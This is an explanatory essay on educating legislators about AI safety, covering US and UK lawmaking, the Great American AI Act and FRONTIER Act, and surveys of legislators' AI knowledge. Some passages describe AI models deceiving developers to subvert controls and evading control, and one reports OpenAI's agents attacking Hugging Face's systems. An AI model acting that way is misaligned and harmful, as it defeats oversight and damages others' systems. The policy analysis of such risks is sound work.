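# Educating legislators about AI safety and keeping them engaged

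## How legislatures make AI law and where knowledge enters

Educating legislators about AI safety means teaching them and their staff enough about advanced AI to make sound law about it. These legislators include members of Congress, MPs, peers and state representatives. The organizations trying to teach them include universities, think tanks, campaign groups and AI companies.

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, such as the large models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and the chatbots and software agents that run on them. AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. AI governance is broader and includes the laws, institutions and company practices that direct how people build and use AI. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a safety question.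 Legislatures can settle the governance questions, such as who has to test for that, who sees the result, and what happens to a company that skips the test.

By mid-2026, legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 bills governing AI that year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Most bills in any legislature die, so this figure better reflects how often legislators have to think about AI than how much law they make. Congress passes very little AI legislation. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selection of bills that the law firm updated on 3 August, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. Most of the other bills have not moved past introduction. The tracker's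 bills cover robocalls, sports betting, music licensing, chip exports and insurers' use of AI to refuse treatment, so a member who never asked to work on AI will still encounter it in a health or gambling bill.

### Members, staff and support agencies

Members of Congress have to vote on every subject that government touches. Each member has personal staff, and the staffer who handles AI usually handles several other subjects too. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that such staffers come to him with little more to go on than "my boss wants to do something on AI".

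Committee staff work for a committee's chair or its senior minority member. They specialise in the committee's field and do much of the work on bill text, hearing plans and amendments. The support agencies serve Congress as a whole. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and sets out policy options, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill would cost. Congress also had a support agency for technology, which it closed in the 1990s.

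These differences matter when choosing whom to teach, because an hour with a member's personal office may produce a co-sponsor, while the same time with committee staff may change a definition in the bill's text.

### The Great American AI Act, stage by stage

On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which is bill text that sponsors release for comment before formally introducing it. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would require companies that train frontier models and take in more than $500 million a year to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. It would also bar states from regulating the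 development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how models are used.

The draft has not become law. On 23 July the sponsors introduced its frontier-safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The latest report, Faisal's *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (2026), dates from 27 November, when the sponsors had released a revised outline and the bill was not moving.

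Any member may introduce a bill, but a committee's chair chooses which bills the committee takes up. In a routine July notice, *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 29 Bills* (2026), Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, set the date and the list of bills for a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends bills and votes on them. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on one of that committee's subcommittees, but neither has a leadership role on the committee, as IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out, so they cannot schedule their own bill. Chairs hear from party leaders, constituents, lobbyists and their own staff. At this stage, they need a rough technical judgement about which dangers are real and which can wait.

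Drafting requires much more knowledge. The sponsors and their staff settle the policy, and the House's lawyers, in the Office of the Legislative Counsel, turn it into statutory language. Some of the material probably comes from earlier bills. Steptoe's tracker includes an earlier AI Fraud Deterrence Act from two other members, and the June draft has a subtitle called "AI Fraud Deterrence". The definitions are the hard part. The draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and it counts later fine-tuning towards the total. It uses computing power as a proxy for ability because a company can add up its operations, while nobody can measure dangerousness as precisely. But as methods improve, a model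 below the threshold may be able to do what only models above it could do before, and whoever picks the number has to guess how soon.

"Catastrophic risk" needed a definition too. The draft's version is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several ways:

- it gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
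- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

Licensed outside auditors would then assess whether a company's precautions are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of each. Auditors have no settled method for estimating the probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened, so a legislator who votes for the clause is in effect betting that such a method will be found.

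In comments on the draft, Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to loss of control but also opposed overriding the states. The July bill kept a national standard but made many other changes. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill, and co-sponsor Scott Franklin said it now tied coverage to a company's spending on AI research and development.

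Two of the changes show how much can depend on a phrase. In June a "critical safety incident" meant tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), a failure of its safeguards, or loss of control. The July definition, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), drops the general item on failed safeguards. It adds a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this happens "outside a designed evaluation" and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The evaluation condition makes sense only to someone who knows that researchers deliberately provoke deception in tests. Without it, companies would presumably have to report deception they had provoked in their own tests.

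The other change concerns who would carry out the law. The June draft gave the job largely to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing unit for testing AI models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July bill never mentions CAISI and gives nearly everything to a new under secretary. The post argues that CAISI is short of money and talent, but that a new office would probably do no better. A reader of the bill who did not already know that the government's testers work at CAISI could miss the change.

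Hearings come next, if the chair wants them. The chair and the majority's staff choose most of the witnesses, the minority calls some of its own, and each member has a few minutes for questions, which staff have often written. Members need to be able to ask follow-up questions. When a company witness testifies that a model passed its safety tests, members learn little until someone asks who ran the tests, which version of the model was tested, and what result would have counted as a failure.

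At the markup, members have to judge other people's wording, often based on a short explanation. The House Science Committee took up ten AI bills in June 2026. According to *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, published by the committee's Democrats, Obernolte replaced the whole text of the AI Security and Innovation Act, and the committee then accepted changes to the new text from Bill Foster and Valerie Foushee by voice vote. Foushee and Obernolte each withdrew another amendment. The committee's Republicans recorded the final vote as 29 to 0. Agreement may be harder on the FRONTIER Act. According to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer, and Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, began pressing to add language on containment. Containment means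 keeping a model inside the environment where its developer is testing it. To vote sensibly on such an amendment, a member has to know roughly what engineers can guarantee.

After a House bill leaves committee, the majority's leaders decide whether it gets a floor vote. On 16 September ten members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, wrote to the leadership asking for urgent action. They pointed out that committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan bills, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). A day later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) stated in its headline that none of the 11 had reached the floor. Leaders do let some AI provisions through, such as the chatbot rules in the KIDS Act, a children's online safety package that the House passed on 29 June.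 Most members voting on such a bill attended none of its hearings, so they rely on a staff summary and colleagues they trust, and they mainly judge whom to believe. The Senate then has to agree and the president has to sign. Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

An act can authorise spending, but an office gets its budget only when Congress appropriates the funds, and different committees handle appropriations. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Franklin said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that he was already seeking extra money for the center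 in the 2027 appropriations. Appropriators need to know roughly what competent testing costs, in both salaries and computing. If they guess too low, the center won't be able to carry out all its duties under the law.

Oversight begins once a law is in force, and it may be the stage that requires the most technical knowledge. The FRONTIER Act leaves many of the rules to the new under secretary, including minimum requirements for companies' risk frameworks and the licensing of auditors, with 180 days to write each set. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. Congress would later have to judge whether the secretary was right to issue such an order, or right not to. Its committees can question officials, demand documents, and use the GAO. The June draft would have had the GAO audit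 the measures that protect model weights, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Who writes the text in a parliamentary system

Congress writes this much detail itself because of how the US government divides power. The Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, cabinet members cannot sit in it, and the president's party often doesn't control both chambers. Members who distrust the administration have good reason to spell out what an agency must do. The Supreme Court gave them another reason in 2024, when it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so a court may now settle whatever Congress leaves vague. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said in Transformer that civil servants do more of the policy work in a parliamentary system, whereas Congress has to write the laws with members and staff who are rarely at the leading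 edge of science.

In the United Kingdom, ministers decide what the government will legislate on, civil servants work out the policy, and specialist government lawyers draft the bill. A British AI bill would therefore reach Parliament with its thresholds and definitions already in place, after officials had consulted the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. MPs and peers would question ministers about the text and try to amend it, though the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its time.

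So the people who most need teaching differ between Washington and London. In Washington, they include members and staff in both parties, both chambers and several committees, since any of them may write or block a clause. In London, someone who wants a different definition in a bill would do best to start with the officials and the minister. MPs need to be able to ask the minister why the bill has a particular computing threshold, and to recognise a poor answer, more than they need to know how to set one. But ministers come from Parliament, and a backbencher who learns the subject now may be running the department in a few years.

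The contrast is one of degree. US agencies comment on draft bills and write the rules that follow, and presidents act alone when they can. Days before the June draft appeared, for example, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. British backbenchers can introduce their own bills, though few become law without the government's support.

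## Why AI policy needs politicians who understand it and stay with it

A bill like the FRONTIER Act needs someone to sponsor it, someone to schedule it and, if it passes, someone to notice a few years later that its definitions no longer fit the technology. The case for educating legislators is that most of these people have to be politicians, and that they will do the job badly if they don't understand AI. It rests on four premises:

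1. Developers' private incentives leave some serious risks unaddressed, so the public needs binding rules.
2. Only elected politicians can enact, fund and defend such rules.
3. Choosing among rules takes understanding, because plausible wording can miss its target.
4. AI changes faster than statutes, so one burst of legislative activity is not enough.

If all four are true, a legislature needs at least some members who know the subject and keep working on it for years. By this argument, a good law is unlikely without such members, and one that passed anyway wouldn't stay good. Teaching legislators still doesn't guarantee that a law will pass.

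### Developers' incentives

A company that releases a powerful model early gets the revenue, the customers and the prestige. If the model then helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have dealt with the company. Courts could in principle make the company pay, but the victims would have to trace the harm to one model, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. So a company that counts only its own gains and losses will test its models less than the public would want.

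Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse. On 30 November, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits or endorsed them within hours of one another, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one.

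An executive who asks for regulation may be seeking an advantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and startups can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unregulated race was a recipe for terrible outcomes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons to distrust the remedy, but they do little to weaken the premise. If Amodei is sincere, a leading developer believes its industry's incentives are dangerous, and if he is seeking an advantage, commercial interest is shaping a company's safety policy, which supports the premise.

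Companies sometimes hold back without a law requiring it. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. But a company can't make its rivals do the same. In September the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and by early December VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws or real enforcement.

The case for binding rules is strongest where the harm falls on people other than the developer and its customers, as it would in a biological attack or a loss of control. If a coding assistant deletes its customers' files, the customers leave, so the developer already has a strong reason to fix it.

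### What only a politician can do

People other than legislators can also restrain AI companies. Judges can develop liability law, though slowly and usually after someone has suffered harm. Insurers can refuse cover. A president can issue an executive order, as Biden did in 2023, but Trump rescinded that order soon after returning to office (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). A statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, and it applies even to companies that would never sign an accord. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and requiring them to do so calls for a legislature.

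Legislators also control the budget, and they have to defend a law after it passes. The host of the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Making AI policy* (2025) noted that the House had passed a measure overriding all state regulation of AI, though Congress ultimately left the states free to act. A year later, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act revived the idea for state rules on model development. State legislators who had worked on AI laws therefore had to defend them in Washington twice in about a year, before anyone could know much about how well the laws worked. Insurers and standards bodies could not have defended the laws for them.

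Many people besides politicians can influence what an AI company does, but a rule that binds every developer and outlasts the current president needs the support of elected politicians.

### Wording that misses its target

*Deciding how to respond*, a 2025 framework, describes how policymakers must decide under uncertainty whether to act on an AI system and, if so, which policy instrument to use. It also cites earlier work that attributes much of the difficulty to uncertain definitions, since "AI system" covers so many kinds of thing. A definition wide enough to cover every dangerous system will probably also cover a lot of harmless office software.

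The computing threshold in the June draft shows how a precise rule can go wrong. It is based on how developers have mostly built frontier models, with enormous computing power spent on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says this method helps regulators in two ways. They can see who is using it, which the paper calls legibility, and their rules can be efficient because they burden only the few companies that can afford it. Both advantages would probably shrink if new abilities came from somewhere else. For example, developers can already improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, and a threshold on training operations doesn't count that computation. A member who doesn't understand what the threshold measures can't spot this gap.

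Much of the argument about startups is also about where to set this threshold. Sacks objected that Amodei's rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards. A high threshold spares small firms but misses dangerous small models, and a low one does the reverse. Legislators who understand the technology can see this tradeoff, but they still have to judge which mistake is worse.

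Members can also be wrong about what the law already does. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of LessWrong posts, Mass_Driver (2025) recalls meeting at least five congressional offices in December 2024, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, that were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. This is an advocate's account, since Mass_Driver is the pen name of the head of the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for AI safety legislation. The mistake matters because a staffer who thinks employees already have protection will see no point in a bill to protect them.

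Most members can follow a colleague they trust, so not every member has to understand all this. The trusted colleague does have to understand it, as does anyone who has to defend a clause in a negotiation. A sponsor who took a definition from an expert without learning the reason for it will struggle to explain why a "minor technical change" would ruin it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, wrote that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Early on, nobody has enough information to know what the technology will do. Later, people lack the power to change it easily because companies have invested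 in it, customers depend on it, and workers have built their jobs around it. City planners in 1910 could have kept cars out of town centres cheaply, but had little idea of what cars would do to towns. By 1960 the effects were obvious, but keeping cars out had become harder and more expensive.

Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), generative AI spread so fast that many of its risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

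AI faces both sides of Collingridge's dilemma. Chatbots are already hard to change because companies, schools and people's habits now depend on them. Using AI models to develop their successors is a newer practice, and Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is an attempt to steer it while that is still easy. Nobody can yet show how much harm the wait would prevent, as Collingridge would have predicted for a rule proposed this early.

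Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) explains that the usual answer is to keep a technology flexible, or corrigible, so that people can correct it when they learn more. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers two solutions. Regulators can keep their rules agile, or researchers can study early on which futures are likely without regulation and which rules people living in those futures would accept.

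Statutes can express these ideas in fairly ordinary clauses. Duties to report incidents and test results give the government information earlier. A threshold that officials may revise, a compulsory review after two years, or an expiry date makes the law easier to change. But each of these clauses creates work for a later legislature. Someone has to read the reports, and if nobody in the chamber remembers what a law was for when it expires, the expiry amounts to a repeal. Legislators can't rely on public pressure to remind them, because public concern tends to surge after alarming events and then fade (the issue-attention cycle). This later work is the main reason to want legislators who stay with the subject, even if the first law is very well drafted.

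The gap between law and technology can also narrow. Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, told the Niskanen Center that policy lagged behind renewable energy about 25 years ago, and that policymakers gradually learned more and caught up, partly by involving the big utilities. Parinandi thought AI might follow the same path, but noted that its industry is more concentrated. That should make the industry easier to coordinate, but harder to persuade if its few large companies all want the same thing.

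Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a different view of the timing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years, so they would ask whether regulators can safely make the trials faster. They see institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They also criticise people who treat slowing the models down as the main way to keep society safe.

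On this view, getting the frontier AI bill right is a smaller part of legislators' work. The rest is in health, transport, courts and employment, and includes many decisions that never come before a technology committee. The argument then depends less on the premise about developers' incentives, but sustained attention matters more, because reforming a drug regulator takes more than one legislative session.

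### Leaving it to expert agencies

Legislators created agencies to decide the safe dose of a drug and how often an airline must inspect an engine, and they could do the same for AI. An agency can hire people who test models for a living, and it can revise a threshold without a new act. The early history of electricity gives this idea some support. According to Parinandi, city politicians in the early twentieth century held prices down to please voters, which left firms unable to pay for better infrastructure, and the states later set up public utility commissions. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* lists greater regulatory capacity as one of three options for a less predictable future, along with more transparency and a search for new bottlenecks that regulators could target instead of computing power. Advocates of AI law also favor agencies. The Center for AI Policy's model bill,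 for example, included an Office of Standards whose sole job would be to follow AI's progress and update the bill's technical thresholds.

Delegation reduces what a legislator has to know. A member can leave the number to engineers and ask whether the agency has the power to change it. But a legislature still has to decide which harms the agency should prevent, which companies it covers, and whether it can stop a release or only ask questions about it. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling, Congress also has to define the agency's mandate fairly precisely. Congress also has to return to the agency's budget every year.

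Oversight is the hardest part to delegate. An agency that regulates a handful of rich companies may come to share their views, hire badly, or be too cautious to use its powers, and the committee overseeing it has to notice. The electricity commissions are a warning as well as a model, since Parinandi also recalled that big utilities lobbied the states for regulation and expected to help write it. Legislators had to judge how much of the industry's advice served the public. The more a legislature delegates, the more its oversight depends on someone who can recognize when an agency's answer is evasive.

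### Votes and interests

Many people in Washington would say that Congress understands AI well enough and fails to act on it for the same reasons it fails to act on anything else. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed election security and the budget among Congress's other failures and asked the Associated Press, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Some evidence supports this view. A bipartisan Senate group under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, studied AI and recommended in a 2024 report that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer. There was little follow-up, according to ABC News. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for that, at least among the senators who wrote the report.

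In September 2026 President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and the Speaker of the House largely deferred to the White House. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) judged consensus on federal regulation almost unimaginable that year. The problem extends beyond the United States. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, observes that different people hold different kinds of power over AI and may have little incentive to use it for a common end.

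This is mostly right as an account of why bills die, and an organization that runs seminars for staffers and expects a law to follow will be disappointed. Mass_Driver largely agrees, arguing that everyone involved already understands the developers' bad incentives and that the hard part is beating the opposition. Politicians mostly want to back ideas that look likely to win, so advocates have to show them that a coalition supports the idea.

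But interests and understanding are harder to separate than the objection assumes. A committee chair who thinks AI-designed pathogens are science fiction has no interest in fighting a large company over them. And companies usually present their interests as technical claims. One example is the dispute over whether audits would crush startups. Mass_Driver argues that a developer able to spend a billion dollars on computing can afford a million-dollar audit, while Sacks was talking about firms with small custom models. Both could be right about their own examples, and a bill's threshold determines which firms have to pay. A legislator who can't follow this reasoning has to judge the claims by who is making them.

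Congress can also change its mind fast. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive. Congress and the White House worked across party lines in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and again when Covid-19 arrived. If an AI disaster produces a similar moment, members will vote within days or weeks on whatever text someone has ready, without time to learn the subject first. Teaching them beforehand may do nothing for years and then matter a great deal, so its value is hard to measure and easy for their teachers to overrate.

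### The risks of starting early

Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to avoid haste as well as delay. Legislators who take up AI early may write today's misunderstandings into laws that are very hard to change. Parinandi, who studied 181 state bills on AI, said that lawmakers were working with "super incomplete information" because they knew only partly what the companies wanted and had trouble knowing what the public wanted.

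Mass_Driver replies that an imperfect law protects people until it goes out of date. Waiting makes sense only if drafting will get easier later, which seems unlikely while AI keeps accelerating, or if the outdated law would do more harm than good. Mass_Driver estimates that the Center's own proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion, which is small next to the losses in a catastrophe. These figures come from an advocate of the bill, but the reasoning is sound for duties to report, test and submit to audits, because outdated duties of this kind are likely to do nothing worse than waste money.

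The case for acting early is much weaker for clauses that stop others from acting. If Congress sets a poor national standard and bars the states from setting their own, the states can't repair the mistake, and the country loses the chance to see which of several approaches works. A legislator who understands the dilemma could therefore move early on disclosure and slowly on overriding the states, instead of doing both in one act, as the June draft would have done.

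Early campaigning might also turn AI safety into one party's cause. Mass_Driver thinks about four hours of training can teach most advocates to avoid partisan language, which seems optimistic. However, Parinandi found that states under unified Democratic control were already more likely to adopt AI policy between 2018 and 2022, before most of this campaigning began.

### Researchers and advocates

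The remaining objection is that nobody should teach politicians much until researchers know what to tell them. This was a reasonable position a few years ago. According to Mass_Driver, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety work, saw no consensus in 2021 on how best to respond to AI. By 2023 he was tentatively recommending some policies.

Mass_Driver's series argues against this caution. It treats the expected value of AI governance work as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. If P is close to zero, so is the expected value, however good the research. Policy ideas don't spread by themselves the way useful engineering techniques do, because companies that stand to lose will fight them and legislators' offices have many other demands on their attention. Mass_Driver gives the example of a hypothetical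 staffer who works 3,000 hours a year. Split among six policy areas, with 20 topics in each area and 25 proposals on each topic, that leaves one hour a year per proposal. With interruptions, it may be 20 or 30 minutes. Somebody has to present the idea to that staffer in a form that fits the time available, and then find a politician who will champion it.

Using organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, Mass_Driver counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers in US AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The count leaves out government employees, technical alignment researchers and the Center's own ten staff. Mass_Driver sorted people by job title, made self-described snap judgements about who worked on AI governance, and did not publish the list. The first post in the series was also partly an appeal for donations to the Center.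 Researchers also do some advocacy, but a generous allowance for this only lowered the ratio to nearly three to one. The estimate is good enough to show that researchers were the large majority in 2025, but not what the right ratio would be.

The formula doesn't settle that either. If we assume, very crudely, that Q is proportional to the number of researchers and P to the number of advocates, the same 258 people would achieve the most by splitting evenly, with a product about 48% higher than under the split Mass_Driver found. That supports moving people into advocacy, but not the series' stronger claim that advocates should outnumber researchers. Mass_Driver bases that claim on an analogy with building houses, where one surveyor can help a thousand carpenters but five surveyors can't do much for one carpenter.

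Q can also be negative. A badly designed rule does more damage with strong advocates behind it than with none. Mass_Driver thinks the main proposals are unlikely to be harmful, since most would make a developer consult an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before releasing a very expensive model. That is plausible for a general duty to get a second opinion, but less so for the details of an audit. For example, an audit may need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and more meetings with staffers won't produce a method for doing so.

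Some research is therefore much more useful to a legislator than the rest, and its usefulness depends on timing. Mass_Driver ranks arguments about where to set a computing threshold as three steps removed from changing what developers do, arguing that such work has no effect unless a politician is already listening to advocates for a well-drafted bill. But the June draft had a computing threshold, and the July bill, seven weeks later, tied coverage to research spending. During those weeks, someone who had already done the work on thresholds could have sent it straight to the people writing the definition.

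## How much legislators know about AI

Legislators discuss AI far more than they did ten years ago. Researchers can count that increase, but they have more difficulty finding out how well legislators understand AI. Most of the evidence comes from small surveys in which officials rate themselves, and from written accounts by people who briefed them. So nobody has reliably measured the knowledge gap, the difference between what legislators need to understand to make sound AI law and what they do understand, though most of the evidence suggests it is large.

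### Attention

In the broadest count, which covers 73 countries, Hong Kong and Macao, the number of legislative proceedings mentioning "artificial intelligence" grew more than ninefold between 2016 and 2024, to 1,889. The count comes from Stanford University's AI Index and is cited in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025). In the US Congress, committee reports from the 2023–24 session mentioned AI 136 times, 83.8% more than in the previous session. More parliaments are also taking up AI policy through inquiries, working groups and resolutions. Bar-Siman-Tov cites a count of 50 countries in August 2025. By May 2026, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a regularly updated page from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, listed 68.

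A keyword count gives a passing remark the same weight as a full day's debate, and the growth started from a very low base. The 1,889 proceedings average about 25 per legislature in a year, or about one every two weeks.

Members of Congress also have many more chances to learn about AI than they used to, and companies increasingly provide them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses grew from 13% to 37%, making it the largest group, while academia's fell to 15%.

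### What officials report about themselves

The largest survey covered local officials, who have no direct say over frontier AI companies. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from elected members of county, municipal and township governments, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. Only 30% of officials said they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their position, and 52% said they would not.

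Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the survey waves, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. However, about half of these officials felt unready to make decisions about AI. Officials can reasonably want regulation without knowing how to design it, but they then depend on someone else to tell them what the rules should contain.

These results are dated, since the second wave ended in June 2023. At the time, 57% of the officials thought their local government was unlikely to make AI-related decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to study AI. Hatz and colleagues included no state or federal legislators, who may know more or less than local officials.

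British MPs described themselves similarly at about the same time. For Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), YouGov questioned 108 MPs online in May 2023. Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, yet 44% felt optimistic about it, so at least a fifth of the sample was optimistic about AI without feeling they understood its implications. The sample reflected the make-up of the House of Commons but included only about a sixth of its members, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The July 2024 general election has since replaced roughly half of all MPs.

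Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reported on a more recent poll, an anonymous survey in March 2026 that asked state legislators about their use of AI and their policy views. It was answered by 40 members of Ohio's 132-seat legislature. Most used AI in their legislative work, but 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more in its operations. Some were also undecided about which level of government should regulate AI. The percentages published for that question fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, of whom nine were undecided. In groups this small, one person's answer changes a party's result by four to seven percentage points. Indecision is also weak evidence of ignorance, because someone who has studied the arguments for state and federal rules may have good reasons to be undecided.

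In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80 to 85% of the UK parliamentarians briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally asking a chatbot for help with something like a speech. Their staff were slightly more familiar with it. The estimate comes from meetings between late 2024 and May 2025 on behalf of ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI systems, rather than from legislators' ratings of their own knowledge. Just over a third of the parliamentarians were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

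This is a campaigner's own estimate, and ControlAI works on the assumption that legislators need briefing. The estimate also covers only people who agreed to a meeting. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, who probably knew more than their colleagues. He later sent cold invitations, which may have appealed most to people who felt ignorant. ControlAI had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026). If its staff had opened each one with the same five factual questions, they would have some of the best data on the subject.

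Before designing a training programme, Zambia's National Assembly sent a questionnaire to all MPs and staff. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents indicated that they understood the ethical considerations around AI, 47% that they understood the privacy concerns, and 92% that they wanted continuous training. The assessment also found widespread misconceptions. The published summary doesn't describe these misconceptions, give a response rate or separate MPs from staff. The outside team that helped run the survey went on to deliver the training, so it had an interest in finding a need for it.

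All five sources have serious weaknesses, and most of them cover different people, questions and years, so it would be wrong to average them. In all the older ones, well under half of officials felt informed, and the briefings suggest that this had not changed much in Westminster by 2025.

 

Lack of time seems to explain much of this. García Martínez found that MPs usually have three to five staffers, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and that some peers have none. A trainer of congressional staff told AEI that many had fallen behind on AI because their calendars were full.

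Knowledge also varies widely. At the Inter-Parliamentary Union's webinar, a participant from the UK Parliament divided members and staff into rough thirds: enthusiasts who experiment with AI, people who are curious but unsure how to use it, and cynics who regard it as hype. A questioner from the Norwegian parliament described political advisers getting ahead of the members they serve. In Congress, NOTUS reported, younger members often know more about technology than older ones, and the median senator is nearly 65. For a particular bill, it matters most whether the few people who control its text understand AI, and an average doesn't show this.

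### Misunderstandings recorded in meetings

A specific mistake is often more informative than a self-rating because it shows which decision could go wrong. Some mistakes are about companies or the technology, and others are about the law. For example, some congressional offices were surprised to learn from Mass_Driver that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

One parliamentarian told García Martínez's team that if a company was developing a system with unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it. That is what boards are for!" Anyone who believes this will see little need for outside auditors. But directors may lack the information to judge a model, or may share the company's interest in releasing it.

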